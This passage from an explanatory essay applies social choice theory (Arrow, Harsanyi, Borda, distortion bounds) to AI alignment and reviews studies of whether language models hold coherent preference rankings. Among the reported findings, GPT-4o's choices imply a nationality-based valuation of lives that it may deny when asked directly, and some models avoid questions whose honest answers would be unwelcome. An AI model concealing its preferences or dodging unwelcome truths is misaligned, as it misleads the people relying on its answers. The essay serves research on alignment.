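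Adding a person to the group can remove unanimous preferences but cannot create new ones. If people ranked options at random, three people would agree about a given pair a quarter of the time, and ten people would agree one time in 512. Real people agree more often because they share many needs and tastes.

A majority vote would settle every pair in the example, but the results would form a cycle. Two of the three friends prefer the train to the coach, two prefer the coach to the flight, and two prefer the flight to the train. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. An AI with a complete ranking can't share all three majority preferences, just as it can't share the stamp collector's.

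### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked whether any other rule does better. A rule here takes one ranking from each person and produces a single relation over the options, which we can treat as the AI's. Arrow set five conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: the result is a complete ranking, never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: the result shares every unanimous strict preference.
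- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for x and y depends only on how people rank x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the result always shares.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are at least three options and a finite number of people, at least two. A rule that meets the first four must therefore be a dictatorship, which here means that the AI strictly preserves one fixed person's ranking, whatever the others want.

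Arrow's framework accepts only rankings, so people cannot tell such a rule how strong their preferences are. Independence also prevents the rule from estimating strength from where people rank other options. The Borda count does this by giving an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it. Suppose three people rank train ≻ coach ≻ flight and two rank coach ≻ train ≻ flight. The train gets 8 points and the coach 7. If the two people moved the flight up one place, to coach ≻ flight ≻ train, the train would get 6 points and the coach would still get 7. The coach would overtake the train although nobody had changed their mind about which of the two they prefer. This result can be defended, since people who rank another option between the coach and the train may prefer the coach more strongly, but independence excludes such evidence.

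Arrow left out strength of preference because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) traces this view to the 1930s, when Lionel Robbins and others persuaded economists that comparing utilities between people had no scientific basis. Economists then relied on Pareto comparisons, which can't rank options when people's interests conflict. Sen extended Arrow's framework to include the information Arrow had left out, and a Nobel Prize press release credits him with showing how different assumptions about comparing people affect whether a consistent, non-dictatorial rule exists.

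Rankings may be all that a voting rule should use, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, Sen argued that a planner who ranks alternatives by how desirable they are for society may need to know more. If flying terrifies the first friend and the other two hardly mind how they travel, an AI has a reason to avoid the flight, but the three rankings don't show how strongly each friend feels. Measuring each person's utility on a separate cardinal scale would not be enough, because Sen proved in 1970 that Arrow's conclusion still holds in that case. The AI also needs a common unit for comparing one person's gains with another's losses.

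### Unanimity about gambles

People who disagree about every journey may still agree about some gambles. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that this kind of agreement greatly restricts the AI. Suppose that there are finitely many outcomes and that the AI and all n principals rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that whenever every principal ranks one gamble at least as high as another, the AI does too. Then

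u_A = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + b, with no weight w below 0.

With a single principal, this is the earlier result that the AI either copies her ranking of gambles or is indifferent to everything.

The proof uses Farkas's lemma about linear inequalities. For two gambles p and q, let d(x) be the probability of outcome x under p minus its probability under q. An agent with utility function u ranks p at least as high as q exactly when the sum of d(x)u(x) over all outcomes is at least 0. By assumption, the AI's inequality holds whenever all the principals' inequalities do. By the lemma, this is possible only if the AI's inequality is a sum of non-negative multiples of the principals' inequalities. The differences d(x) add up to 0, so adding a constant b to the AI's utilities doesn't change its inequality.

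Here is an example with two friends who rank the journeys in opposite orders:

| | Train | Coach | Flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| First friend's utility | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Second friend's utility | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| AI's utility, with weights w and 1 − w | w | 0.9 | 1 − w |

They disagree about every pair of journeys, so the Pareto condition on journeys would let an AI rank the coach last. But both prefer the coach to a coin toss between the train and the flight, which is worth 0.5 to each of them. An AI that respects their agreement about gambles cannot rank the coach last, and it ranks the coach first whenever w is between 0.1 and 0.9.

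The theorem does not determine the weights. Equal weights have no definite meaning until someone fixes a common unit for the utilities. Multiplying the second friend's utilities by 20 changes none of that friend's preferences, but the totals become 1 for the train, 18.9 for the coach and 20 for the flight, so the flight comes first. One convention is to put everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but this counts a person who hardly cares about the outcome as much as one who cares a great deal.

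Harsanyi took the theorem as support for utilitarianism, the view that society should maximize total well-being. Sen objected that utilities derived from gambles needn't measure well-being. The 0.9 may partly reflect a dislike of risk, as with the cautious principal who liked the coach only half as much as the train. Suppose the coach gives each friend a well-being of only 0.5, on a common scale where their favorite journey gives 1 and their least favorite 0. Every journey then gives a total well-being of 1, but an AI that adds their gamble utilities with equal weights still puts the coach clearly ahead.

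The objection is stronger against Harsanyi's interpretation than against using his formula in an AI. If the AI's job is to respect what people prefer, including their caution about risk, a weighted sum of their gamble utilities is the right form. But the AI's designers can't defend a particular set of weights by claiming that the sum measures how well everyone is doing.

One could also reject the assumption that the AI should maximize expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that if two people have equal claims to something only one can have, tossing a coin is better than simply giving it to one of them. An AI that satisfies independence and is indifferent about who gets it can't prefer the coin toss. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities. Two people may both welcome a bet because each expects to win, and it is less clear that an AI should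 respect that kind of agreement.

### How reward models combine people's preferences

Developers who train one reward model on many people's comparisons already use a rule for combining preferences. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what that rule is. In an idealized case, this rule ranks responses by Borda score, which here means the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers a response to another randomly drawn response.

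The idealized case assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate, freely adjustable score for each response to a prompt. Write σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) for the probability that the Bradley–Terry model gives to a response that leads by t points. The proof has three steps:

1. At the best-fitting scores, a small change to any response's score r(y) can't improve the fit. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over randomly drawn responses z equals the actual average win rate of y, which is its Borda score.
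2. Define f(t) as the average of σ(t − r(z)) over the same responses z. Every response's Borda score is then f(r(y)), with the same function f.
3. Since σ is increasing, f is too. One response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already found the first step's equation in 1929, while working on how to rank players in tournaments.

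In this idealized case, training satisfies the Pareto condition. If everyone prefers x to y and each person's ranking is transitive, x wins at least as often as y against every other response and always beats y, so x ranks higher. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because training gives up independence, meaning that the ranking of two responses can depend on which others are in the data. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favors responses that most people find acceptable over ones that people either love or hate, which critics see as a bias toward blandness. Some developers first replace the individual labels for each pair with the majority's choice. Training then follows Copeland's rule instead, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote.

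### Near-copies and lost agreement

Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, and the number of versions can change which answer wins. Suppose a user asks how to get to the city, and one response recommends the train, another the coach and a third a flight. People prefer the train response to the coach response 60% of the time and the coach response to the flight response 65% of the time, and they are evenly split between train and flight. Suppose the model also produces a paraphrase of the flight response that people like exactly as much as the original.

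| Response | Average win rate, three responses | Average win rate, with the paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Train | 55.0% | 53.3% |
| Coach | 52.5% | 56.7% |
| Flight | 42.5% | 45.0% |

Although nobody's preferences have changed, the coach response moves into first place because it does well against flight responses and there are now two of them.

Ariel Procaccia and colleagues, whose work the survey describes, correct this by giving less weight to responses that closely resemble others. In the example, each flight response would count half, which restores the original order. They prove that a weighted version of Bradley–Terry training is robust to near-copies if people's preferences change only gradually between similar responses. However, the method requires someone to decide how to measure similarity.

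A real reward model can't adjust each score separately, because it calculates all of them from the same parameters. This can make it reverse a preference that everyone shares. Suppose the model scores responses only by length and politeness, with one weight for each. All the annotators like politeness. Two thirds of them like long responses and one third like short ones, and length matters three times as much as politeness to everyone. They compare three pairs:

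| First response, compared with the second | Annotators who prefer the first |
|---|---|
| 1 unit longer, 1 unit less polite | two thirds |
| 2 units longer, 2 units more polite | two thirds |
| Same length, 0.1 units more polite | all |

The best-fitting Bradley–Terry weights are about 0.48 for length and −0.10 for politeness. The model therefore scores the less polite response in the last pair higher, although every annotator prefers the more polite one.

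The mistake comes from treating a divided group as one uncertain judge. If a single judge liked both length and politeness, the first response should win the second comparison by a larger margin than the first. But two thirds of annotators prefer it in both comparisons, because two thirds like long responses. The model can fit these equal shares only by giving politeness a negative weight. Any single annotator's weights would have ordered the last pair correctly.

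In 2024, Luise Ge and colleagues proved that the same failure can occur among responses to a single prompt. Halpern and colleagues report that the theorem covers Bradley–Terry and many other ways of fitting scores that are weighted sums of fixed features, and that later work extended it to more flexible models. The theorem does not establish how often unanimity fails in practice.

### The welfare lost by seeing only comparisons

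*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how much average utility people can lose because a training method sees their comparisons but not their utilities. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest possible average utility to the average utility that the method achieves. In the paper's model, each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response. This common scale assumes away the problem of comparing utilities between people, which Harsanyi's theorem left open. A person picks x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), so a higher β means that choices follow utility more reliably.

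Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β).

For example, let β be 5. Suppose 20% of people give one response a utility of 1 and all the others 0, while 80% give that response 0 and all the others 0.1. Each pair of responses then splits people almost evenly, because a small group with strong preferences balances a large group with weak ones. The comparisons can't be used to identify the first response, although its average utility is 0.2 and that of every other response is 0.08. If there are many responses, a method based on these comparisons will almost certainly select one of the others, which provides only 40% of the available utility.

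The Borda rule can do worse than this minimum, but Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the square of the minimum:

| β | Chance of picking a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | Minimum distortion for any method | Upper limit for Borda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More reliable judges make the guarantee worse, because their choices reveal less about how strong their preferences are.

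The Borda limit on distortion no longer holds for standard RLHF when a penalty keeps the language model close to its initial probabilities, and distortion can then grow exponentially with β. In one example, β = 10 and the possible responses are a, b and c. Almost everyone assigns utilities of 0.1 to a, 0 to b and 1 to c, but 2 people in 10,000 assign 1 to b and 0 to the others. Nearly all the comparisons in the data involve c. Both a and b almost always lose to c, but b wins slightly more often because of its few supporters, so the reward model scores b above a. If the language model hardly ever gives c at first and the penalty keeps c rare, training moves the model toward b, even though the average utility of a is about 500 times as high.

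Nash learning from human feedback avoids this by doing without scores. It looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time. For the three friends whose majority preferences form a cycle, that policy picks each journey with probability one third. Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the minimum distortion, with or without the penalty. They first show that a person picks a response worth u over one worth v with probability at most

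½ + β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

Averaging over people and responses gives the same bound for the average utilities of two policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against the best policy, so its average utility is at least 4ℓ times the best policy's. The distortion is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the minimum above.

All of this assumes that everyone gets the same policy. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) lets the policy depend on which groups a user belongs to, and proves that such a policy can match the Nash guarantee for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison from each person, the method's average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The method doesn't help when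 people must share one outcome, as friends travelling together do.

### Asking each person for a little more

In the example with the 20% minority, one graded answer from each person would solve the problem. If people could answer "much better" as well as "better", only the minority would answer "much better", and always about the same response.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) studies how much such questions reveal. In its model, each response has a list of features and each person has a weight for every feature. One comparison per person is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. Ge and colleagues reach a different result from Gölz and colleagues because they assume that a developer can ask about any combination of features and that every person's vector of weights has the same length. The second assumption fixes how much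 each person counts, which provides the comparison between people that rankings leave out.

Even under these assumptions, one comparison per person can't show how unequal the results are. If half the population has exactly the opposite weights to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, whatever those weights are, so a developer can't tell which responses leave everyone indifferent and which please one half and upset the other. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of preferences. So does a single question about whether one response is better than another by more than some threshold, for almost any threshold. A developer could then choose a response that satisfies people slightly less on average but more equally.

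These results assume that everyone uses the same threshold for "much better". In practice, some people use strong words more freely than others, and people who know that strong answers count for more have a reason to exaggerate.

### Aligning an AI with a partial social ordering

An AI's designers could also accept that society's preferences have gaps. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment, with the goals of the person or organization operating an AI, from social alignment, with the goals of everyone it affects. In their example, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network, and he leaves it running even though it increases political polarization. The system is directly aligned because it does what he wants, but not socially aligned because of the polarization.

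Since Arrow's theorem rules out a satisfactory complete ranking for society, Korinek and Balwit define social alignment by the choices people generally agree on. If society prefers A to both B and C but can't agree about B and C, an AI is socially aligned as long as it never chooses B or C over A. They see human rights as an existing example of such a partial ordering, because rights settle some questions and leave people free to disagree about others. When the ordering doesn't rank the options, an AI could follow its operator's ranking, unless the question is so contentious that society needs to settle it through politics or law.

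Korinek and Balwit expect larger groups to agree on less, so they suggest relaxing universal agreement to near-universal agreement. This ranks more pairs of options, but the result may no longer be a partial ordering. Suppose ten people rank ten options, all using the same circular list but each starting at a different place. Then 90% of them prefer each option to the next, and 90% prefer the last to the first, so a threshold of 90% would produce a cycle. With n options, only a threshold above 1 − 1/n rules out cycles, by the same arithmetic that Eckersley used for uncertain rankings. Universal agreement never produces a cycle, but it lets a single person with unusual preferences veto any preference the others share.

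### Several values in one person

One person's values can conflict in the same way as several people's preferences. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) ranks the options by each value and combines the values with a weighted sum. In its example, a driver cares about efficiency, measured by time, and sustainability, measured by fuel. The city route scores −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the highway scores −2.1 and −1.2. Neither route is better on both values, so the Pareto condition doesn't settle the choice. If efficiency counts twice as much as sustainability, the totals are −5.6 for the city and −5.4 for the highway, so the driver takes the highway even though it is worse on the more important value.

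Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that the result depends on the units. If the times are in hours, they become −108 and −126 in minutes. With the same weights, the totals are then −218 for the city and −253.2 for the highway, so the driver should take the city route. Calling one value "twice as important" as another means nothing until the units are specified, and the same is true of giving two people equal weights.

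But the weights are easier to find within one person. If a driver chooses the highway, her choice shows that she weights efficiency at most 2.67 times as much as sustainability, in the original units, and further choices would narrow the range. The AI can learn her weights because she experiences both the delay and the fuel bill and decides between them. When the train suits one friend and the flight suits another, neither friend's choices show how to weigh one person's loss against the other's gain.

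*Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* presents a method that sorts people into groups and learns separate weights for each group, instead of one set for everyone. The method assumes that everyone agrees on what each value means. More groups match individual preferences better, but a few clearly different groups describe the society more concisely. The researchers tested the method on real data on train route choices, which suit it well because an AI can recommend a different route to each group.

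## Measuring how far an existing model's ranking agrees

An AI that reverses even one of the principal's preferences fails all four conditions. Any real system probably reverses some, so a developer comparing two systems needs to know how many pairs each gets wrong, and which ones. The conditions also apply only if the AI has a ranking. A language model may not have one, because its choice between two options can depend on which the prompt lists first.

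*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Amanda Askell and colleagues, treats alignment as the overlap between two agents' rankings, so an agent whose only desire is to see a person's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with that person. The paper leaves open exactly what "overlap" means and how many different agents could be maximally aligned with the same person. That number depends on whether overlap includes ties, since three rankings of the journeys share all the principal's strict preferences but only one of them also shares her tie.

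An experiment by Askell and colleagues suggests that partial overlap between rankings can be useful. They put 676 symbols in a random order and trained reward models on versions of it scrambled by 10, 40, 160 or 640 random swaps, then trained them on the correct order. The more swaps, the more comparisons a model needed to learn the correct order. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, it learned more slowly than a model with no earlier training.

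### Counting pairs

The statistician Maurice Kendall proposed a simple measure of overlap in 1938. Kendall's rank distance is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. Four options make six pairs, so if there are no ties, the distance runs from 0 for identical rankings to 6 for opposite ones. Kendall's tau puts this on a scale from 1 to −1. If D is the distance and N is the number of pairs,

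τ = 1 − 2D/N.

Ties need an extra rule, and a common one adds half a point for each pair tied in only one of the two rankings. An AI indifferent among four options is then at a distance of 3 from any strict ranking of them, which is also the average distance of a ranking chosen at random.

Nobody can list every response a language model might give, so developers have to estimate agreement from a sample. Mujing Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, defines what they are estimating. (This is not the Li who wrote the Lean definition.) Suppose we draw a prompt x at random with two responses, y⁺, which people prefer, and y⁻, which they reject. If S is the score that a model gives a response, the measure is

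A = P[S(x, y⁺) > S(x, y⁻)].

A is the pairwise accuracy over a whole population of pairs, from which a benchmark takes a sample. When A is 1, the model satisfies strict preservation on essentially every pair that could come up. If all pairs are equally likely and neither ranking has ties, 2A − 1 equals Kendall's tau. But a tie counts as an error, so a model that is indifferent between all options scores 0, the same as a model that reverses every preference.

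To estimate A to within ε, with a probability of at most δ of missing by more, it is enough to draw

K ≥ log(2/δ) / (2ε²)

pairs independently. For 95% confidence, that means 738 pairs for an error of 5 percentage points and 4,612 for an error of 2 points, however many responses the model could give. The bound covers only the luck of the draw. It doesn't help if people labeled the pairs wrongly or if the benchmark differs from the model's actual work.

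Li measured A for eight Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2. Li scored each response by the average log-probability the model assigned to the response's tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The eight included base models, trained only to predict text, and instruction-tuned models, trained further to act as assistants.

| Parameters | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
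|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 61.5% | 62.5% |
| 1.5 billion | 66.5% | 67.2% |
| 3 billion | 69.3% | 72.3% |
| 7 billion | 72.6% | 77.1% |

Agreement rose with model size and with instruction tuning, although at the two smallest sizes the effect of tuning was within the margin of error. It also varied by subject, and tended to be high for code and lower for questions about safety and refusals. A percentage like 77.1% therefore depends on the model, the scoring method and the set of pairs.

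Li warns against reading likelihood as preference. A response can be likely because it is short or written in a common style. The base models' results support this concern. The largest one reached 72.6% agreement through text prediction alone, and a good part of that may reflect how typical the better answers are.

### What a percentage hides

Suppose the principal's utilities for the direct train, the train with a change, the coach and no trip are now 10, 2, 1 and 0. One AI swaps her top two options, and another swaps her bottom two.

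| | Top two swapped | Bottom two swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs in the right order | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Loss when all four are on offer | 8 | 0 |
| Menus of two or more options with a bad pick | 4 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Loss from each bad pick | 8 | 1 |

Both AIs have an accuracy of 83% and a tau of 0.67. The first takes the wrong train whenever both trains are available, while the second chooses wrongly only between the coach and no trip.

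The gap can be much wider on a long menu. Suppose an AI copies the principal's ranking of 100 journeys but moves her worst journey to the top. It gets only 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, an accuracy of 98%, but it books the worst journey whenever it is available. An AI that keeps her favorite on top and reverses the order of the others has an accuracy of 2%, but it makes the best choice from the full menu.

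It is fairer to weight each pair by the difference in the principal's utilities. In the table's example, the six differences add up to 31, so the first AI scores 23/31, or 74%, and the second scores 30/31, or 97%. Whitfill and Slocum similarly weighted pairs by the amounts their labelers named. Such weighting requires cardinal information, as do the STARC distances, which bound the principal's loss directly.

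Li's second measure, the average of S(x, y⁺) − S(x, y⁻), doesn't solve this problem. It measures how strongly the model favors the preferred responses, but on the model's scale rather than the principal's.

Random sampling can also miss rare mistakes. If a model orders all 738 pairs in a sample correctly, we can be 95% confident only that it gets fewer than about 0.4% of all pairs wrong, and any pairs it does get wrong could be the ones that matter most. Razin and colleagues also found that accuracy is a poor guide to how quickly training will progress.

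### Fitting one ranking to a model's choices

Li's score always ranks the responses to each prompt, because any set of numbers has an order, but a model's choices may not form a ranking. The best-known evidence that they do is in *Utility Engineering* (2025). Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer, using 500 descriptions such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeated each question with the options in both orders and averaged the answers.

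They then gave each outcome a utility that varies at random around a mean μ with standard deviation σ. This model predicts that x beats y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The larger the language model, the better this formula predicted choices it had not been fitted to. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle, compared with 25% for a model that tossed a coin for every pair.

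The utilities also carried over to other questions. In larger models, the utility of a gamble was closer to the average utility of its outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. On open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

A principal may reject a model's ranking even if it is coherent. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and Mazeika and colleagues note that it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

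Their design is less informative about ties and gaps. When GPT-4o had to choose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever option came first. It took the money in both orders when the amount rose to $10,000, and the car in both orders when the amount fell to $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that the model expresses indifference by always choosing "A", the first option. Averaging over both orders turns such answers into an even split, which they show makes the utilities fit better.

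But the same pattern would appear if GPT-4o had a gap, or a threshold like that of Luce's coffee drinker. The small-improvement test would show more, because if $3,000 and the car were tied, GPT-4o should take $3,100 over the car in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues also read greater decisiveness as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. But a complete ranking can contain any number of ties, so an indecisive model's preferences might also be complete.

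### Testing for a single ranking

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, by Aviral Chawla, William Thompson and Jean-Gabriel Young, tested the idea of a single ranking more strictly. Seven open-weight models compared every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. They judged which joke was funnier, which city had more people, which isotope had the longer half-life, and which of two people a driverless car should sacrifice. Each pair appeared with four wordings of the instructions, in both orders, and with random letters as labels.

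The test uses a rule called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks x over y 70% of the time and y over z 80% of the time. If its choices come from one utility function plus the same kind of random noise for every option, the model must pick x over z at least 80% of the time. All seven models broke this rule more than chance would explain on every set of items, even when the wording and order stayed fixed. In one case, GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

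These violations don't refute the formula Mazeika and colleagues used, because it allows a different amount of noise for each option. Suppose x and y have utilities of 1.1 and 1 with almost no noise, while z has a utility of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. Then x nearly always beats y, but x and y each beat z only 54% of the time. That breaks the rule even though the utilities have a single order. A cycle of majority choices, like the one from GPT-OSS, is stronger evidence against the formula, which can't produce a cycle at any noise levels.

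Chawla and colleagues propose that a model has several internally consistent rankings and uses one of them at random for each choice. Their statistical model allowed up to five rankings, and in most cases it predicted choices on new pairs at least as well as a single ranking did. For DeepSeek-R1 14B on the driverless-car dilemmas, they found the equivalent of 4.9 equally weighted rankings. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, they found only one ranking even though the models had failed the transitivity test there too, so multiple rankings can't fully explain the inconsistency.

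Several rankings also do not always mean several sets of values. Denver is the 19th-largest American city, but DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two of its inferred rankings and 41st in the main one. City size is a matter of fact, so this looks like confusion. Chawla and colleagues use "preference" to mean only that a model behaves as if it had such rankings, and they have no independent evidence that the rankings exist inside it.

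A later test found less support for mixtures. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. Each wrong violated one of seven moral principles, such as loyalty, fairness and care for people's physical well-being. Each model made 21 comparisons at each of six levels of severity and in both orders of presentation, which gave 12 sets. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave each answer instead of sampling many answers.

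| Test | Sets that passed |
|---|---|
| The more likely choices form one ranking | 36 of 60 |
| One ranking, with every choice at least 90% likely | 8 of 60 |
| Some mixture of rankings gives the same probabilities | 13 of 60 |

Passing either the first or the third test doesn't guarantee passing the other. The three friends whose majority preferences form a cycle pass the third but fail the first. A model that always chose x over y and y over z, but was evenly split between x and z, would pass the first. It would fail the third because every ranking in the mixture would have to put x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z.

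Passing 36 of 60 sets is far more often than chance would predict. If a coin toss decided each pair, only about one set in 400 would form a ranking of seven principles. But a habit of choosing the first option could also produce a ranking if the prompts always listed the principles in the same sequence. Testing both orders guards against this, and in 26 of 30 cases, reversing the options changed the ranking or the places where the choices failed to form one. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm went from the worst violation to the second least serious.

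Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all 12 sets. Four of the five models passed the first and third tests, and all four put physical harm first and disloyalty last. These rankings matched none of the rankings from the individual sets. A good fit to averaged answers, like the one in *Utility Engineering*, can therefore describe a ranking that the model doesn't follow in any single setting.

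Other studies have found more stability. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) studied choices between films. It reports that eight models' rankings correlated at 0.83 to 0.93 between repeated runs, and that the larger models' rankings correlated at 0.84 to 0.88 between similar wordings. The correlation fell to about 0.3 when the question was which film to recommend to a general audience. This may not be inconsistent, because a good critic would also answer the two questions differently. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices depended on the economic content of a menu and not on its irrelevant features.

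Models also differ greatly in how much the order of the options affects their choices. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), Llama 3.2 3B always picked the first option, while GPT-4o showed little or no such bias. When Gemini 3.1 Pro played the role of a student, price alone predicted all its choices, so its ranking reflected the role as much as the model.

### Stated preferences and actual choices

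A model may rank values one way when someone asks about them and another way when it has to act. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rankings for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. One ranking came from direct questions about pairs of values, and the other from choices in 3,000 dilemmas.

The size of the gap depended on which answers the researchers allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B had to choose every time, its two rankings had a correlation of about 0.2. The correlation rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the direct questions. The researchers excluded those answers from the stated ranking, so it reflected only preferences the model expressed without being forced to choose. When they allowed the same answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to near zero or below for many models, because few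 decisive choices remained.

Forced choice hides ties and gaps in a model's answers, as it does in people's. When asked directly, each model gave neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time. An answer of "equal" suggests a tie, while "depends" could mean a gap or that the question left out something the model needed to know. Telling models their own stated ranking before the dilemmas often made their choices match it less well.

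Both halves of that experiment used hypothetical cases. *Alignment Revisited* (2025), which had earlier compared stated principles with choices in concrete cases, also used hypothetical ones. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object to this in *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), and they required 20 models to carry out the tasks the models chose. More capable models had fewer cycles and stronger preferences, which agrees with the results of Mazeika and colleagues. Several models also had a large bias toward the option in one position, and the analysis subtracted this bias.

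The models tended to avoid questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Other things equal, a model would choose such a question only about one time in seven. A principal who wants honest answers may rank those questions much higher.

A model's estimates of someone else's preferences can also be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked language models how much a person would pay for various items and how much that person would pay to exchange one item for another. The amount paid for an exchange should equal the difference between the amounts for the two items, but no single utility function could faithfully reproduce the models' answers. An AI that ranks options by its model of the principal, as in Worley's Statement 4, may have no stable ranking to copy.

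### Whether these patterns are preferences

If preferences are dispositions to choose, as Samuelson proposed, many language models have preferences. Wang and colleagues adopt this definition, which avoids the question of whether a model feels anything. The strongest argument for it is that a model's past choices predict its new ones. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and predicted 94.4% of their choices on new pairs. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict a model's utilities from its internal activity, more accurately in larger models.

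But Zhou and Ackerman then found that the models did not produce better work for outcomes they had ranked higher. They asked each model to write an essay, a grant proposal, an incident report or a translation for a competition, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won. The model had ranked some of these outcomes high, such as saving people of a certain nationality, and others low. Other language models judged the work and were not told how the outcome had been ranked.

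The work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. Urging the models to do well produced the better text 76.8% of the time, so they were capable of better work. A harmful outcome made the work worse. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the rankings are not desires of the kind that move a person or an animal to act.

That conclusion may be too broad. A translator can prefer one charity to another and still take the same care over every job, and a model may not believe the sponsor is real. Some choices do appear to follow a model's rankings. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study in which models' preferences predicted both their refusals and their advice about donations. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), some models passed up a reward in ways that suggest they were responding to the content of the options. Still, the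 experiment is good evidence that an AI could rank outcomes exactly as the principal does without working any harder to bring about the ones she prefers.

The order conditions require one relation to compare with the principal's, though they don't require desires. If a model ranks options differently when a prompt lists them in reverse order, it may satisfy strict preservation in one format and violate it in another. The studies that measured the effect of capability found that stronger models were more consistent. Newer models have since replaced most of those tested, so current ones may do better.

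In the meantime, a developer can count a pair as correct only if the model makes the principal's choice in both orders. A model that always picks the first option scores 0% by this count, but 50% if the developer averages over the two orders, the same as a coin toss would.
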